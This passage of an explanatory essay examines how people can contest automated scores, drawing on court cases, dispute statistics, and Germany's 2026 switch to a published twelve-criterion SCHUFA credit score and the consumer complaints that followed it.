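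The judge thought that SAS could keep its trade secrets, but that the district could not then use secret scores to dismiss people. The district settled that autumn and agreed not to use the scores for dismissals as long as teachers had no way to verify them. The teachers never had to show that any particular score was wrong. A ruling like this doesn't bind other courts. It also wouldn't help someone refused by a private bank, because constitutional due process applies to public employers and agencies.

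The two courts differed mainly on what a person should be able to check. The Wisconsin court thought it was enough that Loomis could check the inputs, while the Houston judge wanted the teachers to be able to check the calculation as well. A neural network's operator could meet the Houston standard by giving an independent expert the person's inputs, the model and the means to run it, even though no one could put the calculation into words.

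In one respect, a network's scores would be easier to correct than the Houston teachers' scores. SAS calculated the teachers' scores together, and the district said that correcting an error in one would mean rerunning the whole analysis, which could change everyone else's. It was therefore reluctant to correct any errors. A trained network scores each person separately, so a bank could correct the missed payment in Dana's record and score her again without affecting other customers.

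## What scored people report, and Germany's switch to a published credit score

Few people who object to a score go to court, so legal cases show little about what usually happens when someone complains. Surveys, interviews and complaint records include many more people, though each leaves some people out.

### How far people get when they object

In a 2023 survey by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute, 59% of about 4,000 adults said clear procedures for appealing to a human would make them more comfortable with AI. The researchers surveyed a cross-section of the public, so most respondents were probably not thinking of a refusal of their own. People who want a right to appeal might also never use it.

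Interviews can cover a dispute from beginning to end. For *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks interviewed people affected by automated public services in the United States, many of whom she found through organisations that worked with them. Indiana had replaced much of its local casework with call centres and automated processing. Claimants who made a mistake in their paperwork got a "failed to cooperate" notice that did not specify what was missing. One family received such a notice about their six-year-old daughter's health coverage, and got the coverage back after a volunteer from an advocacy group helped them take the case to the state government.

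Indiana's system checked eligibility and did not score risk, but the family could not correct a mistake that nobody had identified, and Dana would have the same problem. The interviews also probably miss many people who gave up alone, because people found through support organisations are more likely than others to have had help.

The best figures on disputes come from American credit files. In a study the Federal Trade Commission reported to Congress in 2012, 1,001 people, chosen to match the national spread of credit scores, reviewed their credit reports with a trained helper.

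| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| Checked their reports | 1,001 |
| Found a possible error that mattered and disputed it | 262 |
| Got at least one change to a report | 206 |
| Moved to a better risk category as a result | 52 |

Almost four in five disputes led to a change, but only one in five changed the person's risk category. Someone without a helper might have missed the error or described it badly. The commission later went back to people whose disputes had not been fully settled. Of the 84 who still thought their reports were wrong, half planned to give up.

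Few people may appeal even when most appeals succeed. According to the health research organisation KFF, private insurers in the US Medicare Advantage programme refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 81.7% of those at least partly, so appeals changed fewer than one refusal in ten. The refusals that nobody appealed may have been better justified, because people with good evidence are more likely to appeal. The insurers also used both staff and software, so the figures aren't limited to automated decisions.

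The German government does not know how many entries at credit bureaus are wrong or unlawful, according to its 2026 answer to questions in parliament, *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher*.

The main evidence about refused applicants in Germany comes from the federation of consumer organisations (vzbv). vzbv (2025) analysed refusal notices that applicants had passed on, and concluded that lenders' vague answers left people unsure why they had been refused and less able to do anything about it. In a separate statement, vzbv describes people who blamed a bad score on wrong or disputed data and then got unhelpful replies from the credit bureaus. People with no complaint had little reason to contact the federation, so neither document shows how common these problems are.

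### Twelve criteria that anyone can add up

In March 2026, the credit bureau SCHUFA replaced its secret scoring formula with a published one. IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?* reports that the new score uses twelve criteria instead of 250, while Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, puts the old number at around 100. Most other things stayed the same, so the change is a useful test of how much a readable score helps.

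As SCHUFA explains, each criterion earns a number of points, and the points add up to a total between 100 and 999. Higher is better. Five of the criteria account for 655 of the 999 points:

| Criterion | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100, just after settling one | 264, with none on record |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards in the past year | 0, from three | 117, with none |
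| Inquiries from outside banking in the past year | 0, from four | 99, with none or one |
| Time at current address | 0, for the first seven months | 94, from 20 years |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0, for the first six months | 81, from 15 years |

A settled default does less damage as time passes. According to SCHUFA, it earns 135 points after one year and 152 after two, and the bureau deletes it after three. If a default is unpaid, SCHUFA calculates no score and only tells the company that the default exists. It also gives no score to minors or to people about whom it has too little information.

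The published points produce some odd results. Someone with no credit card gets 24 points, because SCHUFA sees no credit risk. If she takes out her first card, she gets zero points for the first six months, then 14, and after a year 23, which is still one fewer than before she had the card. Applying for it will also have reduced her points under the inquiries criterion.

Anyone can also compare the criteria with each other. A person who has just settled a default loses 164 points. A person who moves house after 20 years at one address and also makes three inquiries about bank accounts or cards loses more on these criteria, 211 points in all, with 94 for the move and 117 for the inquiries. The inquiries have to be spread out, because SCHUFA counts several within 28 days as one.

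This could be correct, since people who have recently moved and opened several accounts might default more often than people who have just settled a debt. SCHUFA justifies the address criterion by citing statistics in which people who have lived somewhere only a short time are more likely to get into payment difficulties. But its description of the criterion gives no default rates, so readers can add up the points but can't check how well they predict default. It is also unclear whether the pattern holds for people who move but have never missed a payment.

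A neural network could penalize moving house only for people who have also missed payments, which a simple points table can't do. Some of what people dislike about the new score may therefore result from making it readable.

SCHUFA says it dropped the old percentages for clarity. The new points are easier to add up but harder to interpret in one respect, because someone with a score of 695 can't tell from it how many people like her fail to pay. Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act now entitles people to an explanation of what their particular score means.

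Even a published weight can be confusing, because which criterion matters more depends on how the bureau defines "weight". SCHUFA says it halved the weight of inquiries, from 40% in the bank score to around 20%. A person can earn up to 216 points on the two inquiry criteria in the table, which is 21.6% of 999, so the claim seems right if weight means the share of the maximum total. By the same measure, payment defaults have a larger weight, 26.4%. But nobody with a score gets fewer than 100 points for that criterion, so defaults can move a score by only 164 points, while inquiries can move it by 216.

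### The company may have seen a different score

A person who calculates her new score at home may not have the number that a company used to refuse her. At SCHUFA's most recent count, only about 25% of the companies that used its six industry scores had switched to the new one, including eight of its 100 largest customers. SCHUFA expected around 50% of all customers, and 25 of the largest 100, to have switched by the end of 2026. Banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get approval before they switch, so the transition runs until the end of 2028.

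The share of decisions based on the new score could be well below 25%, because large customers presumably request more scores and have been slower to switch. For the older scores, SCHUFA lists the kinds of data that can count, such as past defaults and the length of someone's credit history, but nobody could calculate a score from that list. The Federal Court of Justice's October rulings therefore still matter to many people.

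Some of the alternatives are new. In September 2026, the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung revealed that SCHUFA had been offering lenders a separate mortgage score since the summer of 2025. Hesse reports that lenders request it about 300 times a week. That is few for a bureau with data on more than 68 million people, but a mortgage is probably the largest loan most of them will ever apply for. IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026) reports that some large customers can also get extra information from a pool of 40 criteria, including how many loans a person has and how much they owe on them.

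SCHUFA denied that it had broken a promise, saying it had never announced that it would offer only one score and that the new one was meant to replace the six industry scores. Earlier, heise online's *NextGen Scoring* had described a plan to replace more than 50 scores with a single one, so people had reason to expect more. SCHUFA also advertises that individuals and companies now see the same score. That is true of the new score, but a mortgage applicant might reasonably think she can see whatever her bank sees.

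IT Finanzmagazin criticises the way SCHUFA handled this but defends the banks' need for special scores, since a €500,000 mortgage carries different risks from a €5,000 consumer loan. This is a good argument for a second formula but not for keeping it secret, because SCHUFA could publish a table of points for mortgages as well.

### What people complained about

vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) is based on cases that people brought to consumer advice centres between March and May 2026. The centres wrote up cases that seemed especially striking, so the collection shows what kinds of problem occurred and nothing about how often. It also contains people's own accounts, which the federation did not set against SCHUFA's files.

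Several people's ratings had fallen although their finances and payments had not changed. Someone in Hesse said that their rating had still gone up under the old system, then dropped sharply a day later under the new one. Presumably SCHUFA had applied a different formula to the same record. A lower rating alone doesn't mean that the new formula ranks them as riskier than before. For example, if the old system called the best 60% of people "outstanding" and the new one used that word only for the best 40%, a person in the middle would lose the label even if no one had overtaken her.

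People who asked SCHUFA about their own case often got an answer about the system in general. One person in Bavaria received "only a general explanation" and said that SCHUFA did not respond to their more specific questions. SCHUFA had told the public that old and new scores are not directly comparable, which is accurate but doesn't explain why someone's rating fell. The published formula can explain why a person has 695 points today, but not why she was in a better category last month. To explain the drop, SCHUFA would have to show how the old score had treated the same facts, and it had defended the old formula as a trade secret for years.

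On 18 March, a day or two after the new system launched, someone in Saxony whose score had dropped from "outstanding" to "acceptable" complained that they could not tell which factors were responsible or how to improve it. The new system was supposed to answer those questions. SCHUFA says people can use an online tool to calculate their score from their own data without any knowledge of statistics, but this person may not have found the tool yet. Many people had apparently never used their right to a free copy of their data by post either.

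Other people understood the criteria and objected to them. One asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" Another compared prices regularly and lost points for switching to cheaper providers. Some complained that companies decide when to make inquiries, yet customers lose points for them even if they then pay every bill.

Some of these complaints are easy to check against the published table. One person asked whether living on credit for longer improves a score. For credit cards it does, in a sense, because someone who has held a card for 15 years gets 57 points more than someone who has never wanted one. A 22-year-old objected that the score treated normal parts of being young as risks. Even if he had got a card at 18, he would not yet have the 59 points that SCHUFA awards after five years, so he must be at least 22 points behind someone who has had one for 15 years. But the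 Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Ist der neue Schufa-Score ungerecht gegenüber Jüngeren?* reports that a consumer advice centre thought younger people's complaints were only partly justified, and that regional banks also consider other factors.

SCHUFA has partly addressed one complaint by changing how it counts inquiries. Someone who compares several credit cards within 28 days now loses points for only one inquiry. SCHUFA also says it is working on the problem of contract switching. vzbv points out that data protection law can prevent a bureau from continuing to count a contract after it ends. A customer who closes a 15-year-old bank account to avoid fees might therefore lose the points she earned by keeping it. Letting bureaus keep old contracts on file longer would solve her problem, but it would also let them store more data about everyone.

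### Changing a criterion and correcting a fact

People who know the formula still can't add new evidence to it. A person in Lower Saxony had more than €300,000 available and no debts, but a score of 695. None of the twelve criteria covers savings, so the score can be correct under SCHUFA's rules and still leave out the best evidence that this person could repay a loan. A bank that asks for account statements can take the money into account, but a web shop that decides within seconds whether to offer payment by invoice probably won't.

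When another person asked SCHUFA to review a score, SCHUFA replied that the score was correct and that it could not change it. With a points table, this may mean only that SCHUFA had added up the points properly. If the person was objecting to a criterion, recalculating the total can't settle the objection. vzbv wants lawmakers to consider a hardship procedure that takes account of individual circumstances. Such a procedure would bring back some of the human judgement that scoring was meant to remove, along with the inconsistency between officials.

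A published formula is most useful when a fact is wrong. One person disputed SCHUFA's record of how long they had lived at their address. SCHUFA offered to correct it only if they supplied an official registration certificate, for which they would have to pay, and did not tell them where its date had come from. Suppose someone in this position has a score of 695, and SCHUFA's record wrongly shows that she moved in three months ago:

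| Actual time at the address | Points for the address | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months, as recorded | 0 | 695 |
| 10 years | 63 | 758 |
| 15 years | 75 | 770 |
| 20 years | 94 | 789 |

According to Expatica, the "outstanding" category starts at 776, so only the last correction would put her in it. She can find this out before paying for the certificate. If a neural network produced the score, she would need the bank to re-run the model.

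In both cases, she still depends on somebody else to accept her evidence. Another person in Lower Saxony wrote to SCHUFA in early April to ask for information and a correction, and had received no reply by 3 May. According to the German government, companies must respond to such requests within a month, so the deadline had just passed or was about to. A complaint to the data protection authority could force an answer, but a corrected score would not by itself reopen a loan application that a bank had already refused.

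People can also use the published criteria to challenge the score on legal grounds. For example, Section 37a bars address data from the scores it covers, but it is unclear whether address data includes the date someone moved in, which can be worth up to 94 points. A court could decide this without knowing whether any particular person would have repaid a loan, and the ruling would affect everyone with a score.
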